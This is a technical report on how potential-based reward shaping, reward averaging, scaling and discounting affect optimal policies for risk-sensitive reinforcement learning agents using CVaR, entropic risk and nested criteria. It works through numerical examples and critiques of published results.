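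If end states have zero potential and all other states have negative potential, any step into an end state earns a positive shaping reward, even if the state is a disaster. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, with a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway along its path receives a shaping reward of about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The total shaping reward is the same either way, so the optimum doesn't change. But agents trained with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. The guarantee about the optimum therefore doesn't ensure safe behaviour during training.

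Some bonuses that are not potential-based also leave every return unchanged, because they pay back everything by the end. Bahrpeyma describes one such method, Generalized Reward Matching, which corrects bonuses for exploration. At step t it subtracts a fraction m(t, i) of the bonus Fᵢ received at each step i up to t, rescaled for the delay. The corrected bonuses have the discounted total

Σᵢ γⁱFᵢ (1 − Σₜ m(t, i)),

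where the inner sum runs over the steps from i to the end. The method requires the fractions for each bonus to add up to 1, so the total is zero on every trajectory. The published guarantee concerns expected return, but this calculation extends it to every static criterion.

### One discount factor for shaping, another for the return

Designers may train an agent with a discount factor such as 0.99 but measure risk on the plain sum of rewards. If they also shape with 0.99, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Without discounting, their total is

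γ(Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)) − (Φ(s₀) + … + Φ(s_{T−1}))

= Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)).

The last term depends on how long the run is and which states it visits. When potentials are negative, this term gives the agent more reward for longer runs.

Shaping rewards can add up to more than the reward for the task itself. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. An agent that turns in place at the start for all 324 steps collects 3.24 in undiscounted shaping reward, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 2, including the goal reward. Ranking policies by undiscounted shaped return therefore puts the idle agent first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the successful agent ranks higher, with about 1.8 against 0.96.

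Khabibullaev and Dandekar also examined whether this per-step reward makes agents loop during training. Some of their agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops. They then raised the potential by 1 in every state except end states, so that standing still reduced the agent's reward, but the loops remained. This doesn't conflict with the calculation for undiscounted returns, because their agents maximised the discounted return.

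The leftover can also add risk while keeping the order of the means. In the earlier example, the steady policy collects 2 in two steps, and the erratic policy collects 2.1 in either one or three steps with equal probability. Suppose the potential is −10 until the run ends and 0 at the end, and γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 1 to each step before the last and 10 to the last step. The steady policy's undiscounted total becomes 13, while the erratic policy's becomes 12.1 or 14.1. The erratic policy has the higher mean, 13.1, so an expected-return agent still prefers it. But it scores 12.1 under CVaR with α = 1/2, 12.67 under entropic risk with β = 1 and 12.6 under mean-variance with λ = 1/2, all below 13, so agents using these criteria switch to the steady policy.

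The opposite mismatch also leaves a remainder. If the designer shapes with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but discounts the return, and the final potential is zero, the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})).

The remedy in both directions is to shape with the same discount factor as the return used to measure the agent's risk, which is 1 if that return is undiscounted. Alternatively, the program can record the original rewards separately and compute the risk from them.

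### Averaging rewards over next states

Next-state averaging replaces a reward with its mean given the state and action, which doesn't change expected return. But it can change the choice between a certain 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 3. Averaging gives the flip a constant reward of 1.5, so the flip ranks higher under every criterion that assigns a certain return its own value, even though its actual rewards are still 0 and 3.

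*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) shows the effect on an inventory problem. A warehouse holds up to two units and starts empty. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and any unit left after two periods is worth 1. Demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Ordering two units for an empty warehouse brings −8, 0 or 8 in that period, depending on sales, and averaging replaces this random reward with a certain 0.

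The real and averaged rewards give the same optimal policy for expected return. Ma and Yu then look for the policy with the highest probability of earning at least 9, a problem closely related to VaR. That probability is 0.3125 with the real rewards and 0.1875 with the averaged ones. For a target of 7.5, the probabilities are 0.6875 and 0.25.

Averaging the rewards also leads to bad behaviour. With averaged rewards, the agent can reach 9 only if it sells nothing in the first period, because it then has two units to sell in the second. In reality, this is the worst first period, since the agent has paid 8 and earned nothing. After any sale, the agent cannot reach 9 in the averaged problem, so it has no reason to prefer one order to another. If it then orders nothing, its real chance of earning 9 is zero, because its total never exceeds 8.

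A program that can only handle rewards of the form r(s, a) can still get the right answer if the designer enlarges the state. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make each new state a record of the last transition and its reward. The agent receives that reward one step later, and the program divides it by γ to compensate for the delay. They prove that for every policy in the original task, the new task has a matching policy with the same return distribution. The new task can have many more states, because the number of possible transitions can grow with the square of the number of original states.

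Entropic risk allows a simpler alternative when the randomness in the reward is independent of the next state. The expectation of the exponential splits into a product, so the designer can replace the random reward with its entropic value, computed with risk parameter βγᵗ at step t. At β = 1, this replaces the coin flip with a certain reward of 0.645, so the agent still prefers the certain reward of 1.

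Averaging also matters when inferring rewards from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent, which favours actions with a higher expected return but sometimes picks others, determine the reward only up to shaping and changes that preserve these averages. The inferred reward may therefore be wrong for a risk-averse agent, even with unlimited data. Comparisons between complete trajectories are more informative. If the mistakes people make in these comparisons follow a certain formula, the data determine the reward of every reachable transition up to k-initial shaping, which shifts every return by the same constant.

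### Averaged shaping and advantages

A program that knows the transition probabilities may average only the shaping reward and use γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s). Let

N_{t+1} = Φ(s_{t+1}) − E[Φ(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t]

be the surprise in the potential at step t + 1. Its mean is zero whatever happened before. The averaged shaping reward at step t equals the ordinary one minus γN_{t+1}. If the ordinary rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), the return becomes

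G′ = G − Φ(s₀) − (γN₁ + γ²N₂ + γ³N₃ + …).

Every policy's expected return still changes by the same amount, but the surprises may increase or reduce the spread of returns. For example, with γ = 1, a policy that always has a return of 1 and passes through a state with potential 2 or −2 with equal probability would then have a return of −1 or 3 before the common shift.

With the optimal value function V* as the potential, the surprises cancel all the luck. Let r(s, a) be the original reward, which depends only on the state and action. The new reward is

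r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′) | s, a] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This difference between the action's optimal value and the state's is the action's advantage. It is zero if the action is optimal under expected return and negative otherwise.

A risk-neutral optimal policy therefore returns exactly 0 on every run, and no policy ever returns more than 0. Any monotone criterion ranks this policy at least as high as any other, whatever the value of β or α. Under CVaR and entropic risk it is strictly better than any policy that sometimes takes a worse action, while under VaR the two may tie. Mean-variance isn't monotone, but it gives the same result because the other policies have a mean of at most 0 and are penalized for any variance.

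In the running example, suppose the coin flip leads to a state that pays 3 or a state that pays 0, and the certain option leads to a state that pays 1. With γ = 1, the optimal values of these states are 3, 0 and 1, and the starting state's value is 1.5. Under averaged shaping, the agent receives 0 for choosing the flip and 0 in the next state, whichever way the coin lands. It receives −0.5 for choosing the certain option and 0 in the next state. Both returns are now certain and the flip's is higher, so every risk-averse agent flips.

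Ordinary shaping with the same potential subtracts 1.5 from every return, so it leaves the risk unchanged. The flip now returns 1.5 or −1.5, and the certain option returns −0.5. Müller and Kudenko write that with V* as the potential, optimal actions have a shaped reward of exactly zero. This is true when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, only the average is zero. The difference is essential for a risk-sensitive agent because the shaped reward still varies.

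*MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced reward balancing, which deliberately uses averaged shaping to solve expected-return problems without computing the values of policies. The algorithm keeps changing the rewards until, in every state, the best action's reward is close to 0 and no action's reward is above 0. The agent can then take the action with the highest immediate reward. A version that learns from samples needs no step size, and K machines working in parallel speed it up K-fold.

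In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) study the transformations used in reward balancing, which add γE[δ(s′) | s, a] − δ(s) to the reward for some function δ of the state. This is averaged shaping with δ as the potential. They prove that these transformations can turn any reward function into exactly one balanced form, in which the highest reward in every state is 0.

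Both works cover only expected return, and balancing does no harm under that criterion. But a designer who balances the rewards and then trains a CVaR or entropic agent on them will get the risk-neutral policy. Partial balancing removes part of the risk. If the potential in the example is κV*, with κ between 0 and 1, the flip returns 1.5κ or 3 − 1.5κ and the certain option still returns 1, apart from a shift common to all returns. A CVaR agent with α = 1/2 switches to the flip once κ exceeds 2/3.

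Corrections based on estimated values may also change the risk-sensitive optimum. Bahrpeyma describes Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, which adjusts an exploration bonus so that the best actions stay tied and the others stay worse, according to the learner's estimates of expected return. These conditions don't constrain the spread of returns, so they don't guarantee that a risk-sensitive optimum stays the same.

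### Random potentials

Advice about a state may come as a distribution of possible returns. For example, a doctor might describe several ways a treatment could turn out, or an agent might have learned return distributions on another task. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2022), in *Distributional Reward Shaping*, use such a distribution as the potential, drawing random values of Φ(s) and Φ(s′) to compute the shaping reward. They prove that if each evaluation uses an independent draw, shaping leaves the optimal policies for expected return unchanged.

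The cancellation along a trajectory fails, however. Bahrpeyma notes that the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it only if both have the same value. If X_t is the draw on arriving in state s_t and Y_t is the draw on leaving it, the total shaping reward is

−Y₀ + γ(X₁ − Y₁) + γ²(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Each bracket has a mean of zero, which explains the theorem. But each also adds a variance of 2γ²ᵗ Var(Φ(s_t)), so a risk-averse agent learns to avoid states where the advice is uncertain. Suppose that γ = 1 and the option with a certain return of 1 passes through a state whose potential is drawn as 2 or −2 with equal probability. The difference between two draws is −4, 0 or 4, so the option now returns −3, 1 or 5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its CVaR at α = 1/2 falls from 1 to −1. If the flip passes through no such state, its CVaR is still 0, so the agent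 switches to it.

Drawing the potential once per visit and using that value on both arrival and departure cancels every shaping term except −Y₀, where Y₀ is the starting potential. If Y₀ is random but independent of everything else, it adds the same independent noise to every policy's return. This noise leaves the optimal policy unchanged under entropic risk and mean-variance, but it can change the optimal policy under CVaR. If Y₀ is a fixed number, the optimal policy is unchanged under CVaR too.

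Gimelfarb and colleagues consider agents that choose each action by the risk of the remaining return, and the same difficulty appears there. Let Z be the return from the current state after some action, and U the agent's criterion. Shaping subtracts Φ(s), so the agent compares actions by U[Z − Φ(s)] instead of U[Z]. Their proof extends to a criterion other than the mean if U is additive, meaning that U[X + Y] = U[X] + U[Y] for any returns X and Y. Most criteria are not additive, because combining two gambles can reduce risk.

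If Z and Φ(s) are independent, entropic risk and weighted averages of entropic risks are additive. Shaping then changes every action's score by the same amount, U[−Φ(s)], so the ranking of actions stays the same.

In their other case, Z and Φ(s) are comonotone, meaning that a single random number determines both and they rise and fall together. They use tail value-at-risk, which averages the upper tail and is risk-averse when outcomes are losses. CVaR does the same for the lower tail of returns. Each quantile of a sum of comonotone variables is the sum of their quantiles, so both measures are additive for such variables.

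This result doesn't guarantee the same ranking when shaping subtracts the potential. Suppose Φ(s) equals what the coin would pay, either 3 or 0. Subtracting it from the flip leaves a certain 0, and subtracting it from the certain 1 leaves −2 or 1. At α = 1/2, the flip's CVaR is 0 and the certain option's is −2, so the agent switches to the flip. Adding the potential instead keeps the original order, with a CVaR of 0 for the flip and 1 for the certain option. The proof requires additivity for the shaped return Z − Φ(s) and the potential, but for the certain option these move in opposite directions, so their quantiles don't add.

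Gimelfarb and colleagues also state that entropic utility satisfies U[Z₁ + Z₂] ≥ U[Z₁] + U[Z₂] for all gambles, but doubling one gamble refutes this. At β = 1, the coin flip scores 0.645, so two separate scores add up to 1.289, but the doubled flip, which pays 0 or 6, scores only 0.691. The inequality also fails for risk-seeking versions. If Z pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, then Z and −Z add up to a certain 0, but their separate scores are both positive. Risk-averse entropic utility is instead concave, so a half-and-half mixture of two payoffs scores at least the average of their scores. The error doesn't affect the theorem for the mean or the result for independent gambles, since neither proof uses the inequality. It does undermine their statement that weighted entropic utilities are the only criteria that satisfy all their axioms under independence, because the inequality is one of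 those axioms and these utilities don't satisfy it in general.

Their remedy doesn't depend on the inequality either. The designer scores the advice with the agent's criterion U and uses the result, φ(s) = U[Φ(s)], as an ordinary potential. If the advice is that a state will yield 0 or 3 with equal probability, φ(s) is 0 for a CVaR agent with α = 1/2 and 0.645 for an entropic agent with β = 1. For a static criterion with the translation property and a fixed starting state, the choice of number doesn't affect the optimum, so the designer could also use the mean, 1.5.

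The choice of φ may affect how quickly the agent learns. Gimelfarb and colleagues show that the ideal φ for their agents is the best achievable score of the remaining return, which makes the shaped score zero for the best action and negative for the others. They report no experiments, so the gain in speed is unknown. The program must also use φ of the state the agent actually reaches, because averaging φ over the possible next states would bring back the noise of averaged shaping.

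## Does the answer change when risk is assessed at every step?

When an agent assesses risk at every step, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under weaker conditions. The translation property is enough to keep the best action in each state the same, even when runs start in different states. As before, scaling the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged under CVaR, but under entropic risk β must change too. Calculations without a cited source were derived for this report.

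### Static and nested agents choose differently

A nested agent gives each state the value

V(s) = max over a of ρ(r + γV(s′)),

where ρ covers only the chance in the next step, and end states have value zero.

In the earlier two-step task, a coin pays 0 or 2, the agent then chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble on 0 or 6, and γ = 1/2. Under CVaR at α = 1/2, the certain option is worth 2 in the middle state and the gamble is worth 0. The nested agent therefore takes the certain 2 whatever the coin paid, and the starting state is worth 1. The static agent gambles after a 0, which raises the CVaR of the whole return to 1.5.

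Muni and colleagues describe nested policies as often too conservative. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, show that nested CVaR can also overestimate the value of the whole return. Suppose that γ = 1 and a run ends with return 0 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it reaches a second step, which gives a reward of 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. At α = 1/2, the nested CVaR is 0.5 at the second step and 0.25 at the start. The whole return is 0 with probability 7/16, and its static CVaR is only 0.125.

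Mortensen and Talebi give a reason to prefer the nested form anyway. A static agent may enter a dangerous state as long as the risk of the whole run stays acceptable, while a nested agent has an incentive to avoid such states at every step.

The nested score also depends on when the agent learns the outcome of each chance event. As shown earlier, under CVaR at α = 1/2, adding independent noise of +10 or −10 to both options makes the agent switch from a certain 1 to a coin flip for 0 or 3. The nested agent also switches if the noise arrives in the same step. If the noise arrives one step later, with γ = 1, it subtracts 10 from each score, and the agent keeps the certain option, which scores −9 against −10 for the coin flip. Comparing return distributions is therefore not enough to show that a reward change preserves the optimal policy, and shaping needs a separate proof for the nested score.

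### Shaping lowers every value by the potential

Let V′ be the value under the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with zero potential wherever a run can end. At the end of a run both values are zero, so V′ = V − Φ holds there. Now suppose it holds for every possible next state. Then the shaped score of action a in state s is

ρ(r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′))

= ρ(r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′))

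= ρ(r + γV(s′) − Φ(s))

= ρ(r + γV(s′)) − Φ(s).

The random term γΦ(s′) cancels inside ρ. The remaining term, −Φ(s), is known when the agent acts, so the translation property moves it outside ρ. The value of every action in s changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Backward induction extends this result to every state in a task with a fixed number of steps. The same argument works for the value of any fixed policy.

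For tasks that never end, the argument also needs the equation for V to have only one bounded solution. It does if ρ is monotone and has the translation property, because one update then brings two guesses for V that differ by at most d within γd of each other. The same is true of the shaped equation, which V − Φ solves, so if Φ is bounded, V − Φ is its only bounded solution.

Shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the start state varies, because the nested agent never compares one start with another. In the earlier example, one start always returned 10, and the other, A, offered a choice between a certain 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 4. Shaping that added 9 to the returns from A made the static CVaR agent switch. The nested agent takes the certain option at A with or without shaping, because it values that option at 1 and the flip at 0 before shaping, and at 10 and 9 after.

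### Keep the shaping reward inside the criterion

The cancellation fails if a program averages the shaping reward over next states and adds it outside ρ. The score becomes

ρ(r + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

which equals the original score minus Φ(s) only in special cases, such as when the next state is certain or ρ is the mean. In the earlier example of averaged shaping, with the optimal values as the potential, the part inside ρ is zero for both options. Only the averages outside count, so every agent flips, as under the static criteria.

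Shaping is easy to misapply in a common variant of the nested criterion, V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γρ(V(s′))], because its reward cannot depend on the next state but the shaping reward does. Mortensen and Talebi use this variant, as do Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011) in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*. Adding Φ(s′) to V(s′) inside ρ and subtracting Φ(s) outside solves the problem, and the same induction then shows that the optimal policy is unchanged.

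For entropic risk and rewards of the form r(s, a), the two versions differ only in their parameter:

ρ_β(r + γV) = r + γρ_{γβ}(V).

At γ = 0.9, β = 1 with the discount inside corresponds to 0.9 with the discount outside.

### Scaling and discounting

Multiplying all rewards by k multiplies every nested CVaR value by k, because k factors out of ρ at each step of the same backward argument. With nested entropic risk, the scaled task's values at β are k times the original task's values at kβ. To keep the optimal policy unchanged, the designer must again divide β by k.

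Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat both criteria as members of the family of optimized certainty equivalents, all of which have the translation property. Shaping therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the nested form of each. The paper also states that, for the whole family, ρ(kX)/k approaches E[X] as k goes to zero. CVaR is an exception, since the ratio for the coin flip at α = 1/2 is 0 for every k.

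Discounting is a scaling too, and it raises the question of whose units the agent uses. Suppose it values everything in units of reward at the start, where a reward at step t counts γᵗ times. Its recursion is then

W_t(s) = max over a of ρ(γᵗr + W_{t+1}(s′)).

Replacing W_t with γᵗV, where V is the same at every step, requires ρ to be positively homogeneous so that γᵗ factors out of it. CVaR has this property, so planning in starting units gives the same policy as planning in current units. With entropic risk, factoring out γᵗ changes β to γᵗβ, so planning in starting units gives the static recursion instead of the one with a fixed β.

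*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* proves that dynamic programming finds a plan that is optimal at every time if the risk measure at each step is monotone, translation-invariant and positively homogeneous. Without discounting, positive homogeneity is unnecessary. Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, and the paper shows that its ranking of two possible bills can reverse over time. A $1,000 bill is due in a year with probability 0.3, and a $2,000 bill is due in two years with probability 0.1. The yearly discount factor is 0.92 and the risk parameter is 0.001 per dollar. Today the later bill has the lower entropic risk, $367 against $373. Just before the first year is up, with nothing new learned, it has the higher risk, $425 against just under $416.

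The choice of units doesn't affect shaping. In starting units, induction using only the translation property gives W′_t = W_t − γᵗΦ.

### How much data nested entropic risk needs

With a fixed β, nested entropic risk has a stationary optimal policy, but in the worst case the number of samples needed to learn it grows exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ). Mortensen and Talebi proved a lower bound that grows like exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). Their algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities from a simulator and plans as if the estimates were correct, needs a number of samples that grows at most like exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)). The gap between these bounds is wide, since at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the exponential factors are about 22,000 and 485 million.

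Shaping doesn't reduce this requirement. For any set of samples, the induction also holds in the estimated task, so the shaped values there equal the unshaped values minus Φ and have the same errors.

### Utilities applied to prediction errors

An agent without a model can learn from its prediction errors. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action. After each transition it calculates the temporal-difference error,

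δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves Q(s, a) by a small multiple of δ. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, move it by a multiple of u(δ) instead, where u is an increasing utility. (They also allow a constant acceptance level, which is zero here, with u(0) = 0.) Learning settles when u(δ) averages zero, so that Q(s, a) is the number m that solves

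E[u(r + γV(s′) − m)] = 0.

Raising every outcome by c raises m by c, so the rule optimises a nested criterion with the translation property, whatever the shape of u.

Shen and colleagues credit Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) with an earlier rule of this kind, which multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. For the coin flip, the equation is (1 − κ)(3 − m) = (1 + κ)m, so the score is 1.5(1 − κ), and the agent prefers the certain 1 when κ is above 1/3.

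Shaping leaves the errors themselves unchanged once the estimates have moved by Φ. If Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in every state, then

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) + Φ(s) = δ.

Hence u(δ′) = u(δ). Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem requires a utility whose slope stays between two positive limits, so they truncate or approximate steep utilities such as the exponential. The equality still holds if the error is truncated, because the error is the same with and without shaping.

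Applying the utility to the reward instead of the error removes this protection. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent multiplies gains by 0.5 and losses by 1.5. A route through a state of potential 2 collects shaping rewards of +2 and −2, which the agent counts as 1 − 3 = −2. The agent may then avoid the route, although shaping has not changed its return.

Shen and colleagues compared the two designs on 30 people who each played 80 rounds of a three-step investment game. Applying a utility to the error improved the fit over ordinary Q-learning by 500 points on a score that penalises extra parameters, while applying one to the reward improved it by 23 points. This supports the error-based rule as a description of people, but doesn't show that it is the right objective for an artificial agent.

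### Which of these utilities tolerate scaling

Multiplying the rewards by k has the same effect on choices as replacing u(δ) by u(kδ). The choices stay the same if u(kδ) is a positive multiple of u(δ), as it is when u is a straight line, a line with a kink at zero, or a power function with the same exponent for gains and losses. The table gives the coin flip's score at three scales, at which the certain option scores 0.1, 1 and 10.

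| Utility of the error | Rewards ÷ 10 | Original | Rewards × 10 | Tolerates scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 | Yes |
| Mihatsch–Neuneier, κ = 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 7.5 | Yes |
| √δ for gains, −2√\|δ\| for losses | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 − exp(−βδ), β = 1 | 0.139 | 0.645 | 0.693 | No |
| √δ for gains, δ for losses | 0.242 | 1.303 | 5 | No |

The exponential utility gives nested entropic risk, so dividing β by k offsets multiplying the rewards by k. In the last row, the agent takes the gamble at the original scale but the certain option once the rewards are ten times larger. To keep the agent's choices the same, the designer has to divide the coefficient on gains by √k and the coefficient on losses by k. Shen and colleagues fitted separate exponents for gains and losses to each person, so their fitted parameters depend on the unit of money. A truncation limit is also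 in units of reward, so it must be multiplied by k too.

### Shaping is a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that starts from estimates Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with one that starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives none. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, as they do under the usual exploration rules. The proof compares temporal-difference errors, so by the calculation above it extends to any utility u. The potential must again be zero at end states, where both learners keep the value fixed at zero.

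*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the learners must see the same samples. The conditions are less strict than they sound when the estimates are stored in a table. Two learners that start with the same action probabilities generate experiences with the same distribution, and the equivalence carries over from step to step. Choosing a neural network's weights cannot set its starting estimates exactly to Q₀ + Φ, but adding Φ to its output as a fixed term would restore the match.

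So shaping can change how fast a learner finds the best policy. Wiewiora points out that if estimates start too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. In experiments on a 25 × 25 grid, with the optimal values as the potential, Müller and Kudenko found that the starting estimates had a large effect on convergence. They argue that starting slightly below zero is best.

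Low potentials have a further drawback for a risk-averse learner. With κ = 0.5, a positive error moves an estimate up only a third as far as a negative error of the same size moves it down. Potentials that are too low therefore take longer to correct than ones that are too high by the same amount.

### Agents that learn the return distribution

Distributional agents learn the whole distribution Z(s, a) of the future return. In each state, a common risk-averse version picks the action whose Z has the highest CVaR. Shaping lowers every outcome of Z(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, and scaling multiplies each CVaR by k, so neither changes the agent's choices.

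Lim and Malik prove that the rule in general reaches neither the static nor the nested CVaR optimum. The following example, with α = 0.2 and γ = 1, is a numerical version of the kind of task their proof uses. A gamble has two stages, each with a 0.3 probability of bad luck, and pays 1 unless the agent has bad luck in both. The return is 0 with probability 0.09, and its static CVaR is 0.55.

If an agent following the rule can swap the gamble for a certain 0.05 before the first stage, it keeps the gamble, as the static agent does. The nested agent swaps, because after one piece of bad luck it values the rest of the gamble at 0. If the offer comes only after bad luck in the first stage, the agent following the rule considers only the remaining return, which has a 30% chance of being 0, and swaps, as the nested agent does. The static agent keeps the gamble, because swapping would lower the CVaR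 of the whole return from 0.55 to 0.05. The rule therefore matches the static criterion in the first task and the nested criterion in the second. Similarly, *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that existing distributional methods cannot guarantee even an improvement in the risk measure.

Lim and Malik's remedy is to track a budget, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, starting from the α-quantile of the learned return. Shaping again leaves the choices unchanged if both the starting quantile and the rewards come from the shaped task. Lim and Malik prove that this procedure follows the static optimum when that optimum is unique and depends only on the current state, and when the agent already has the correct return distributions. Whether learning always converges to those distributions is an open question.
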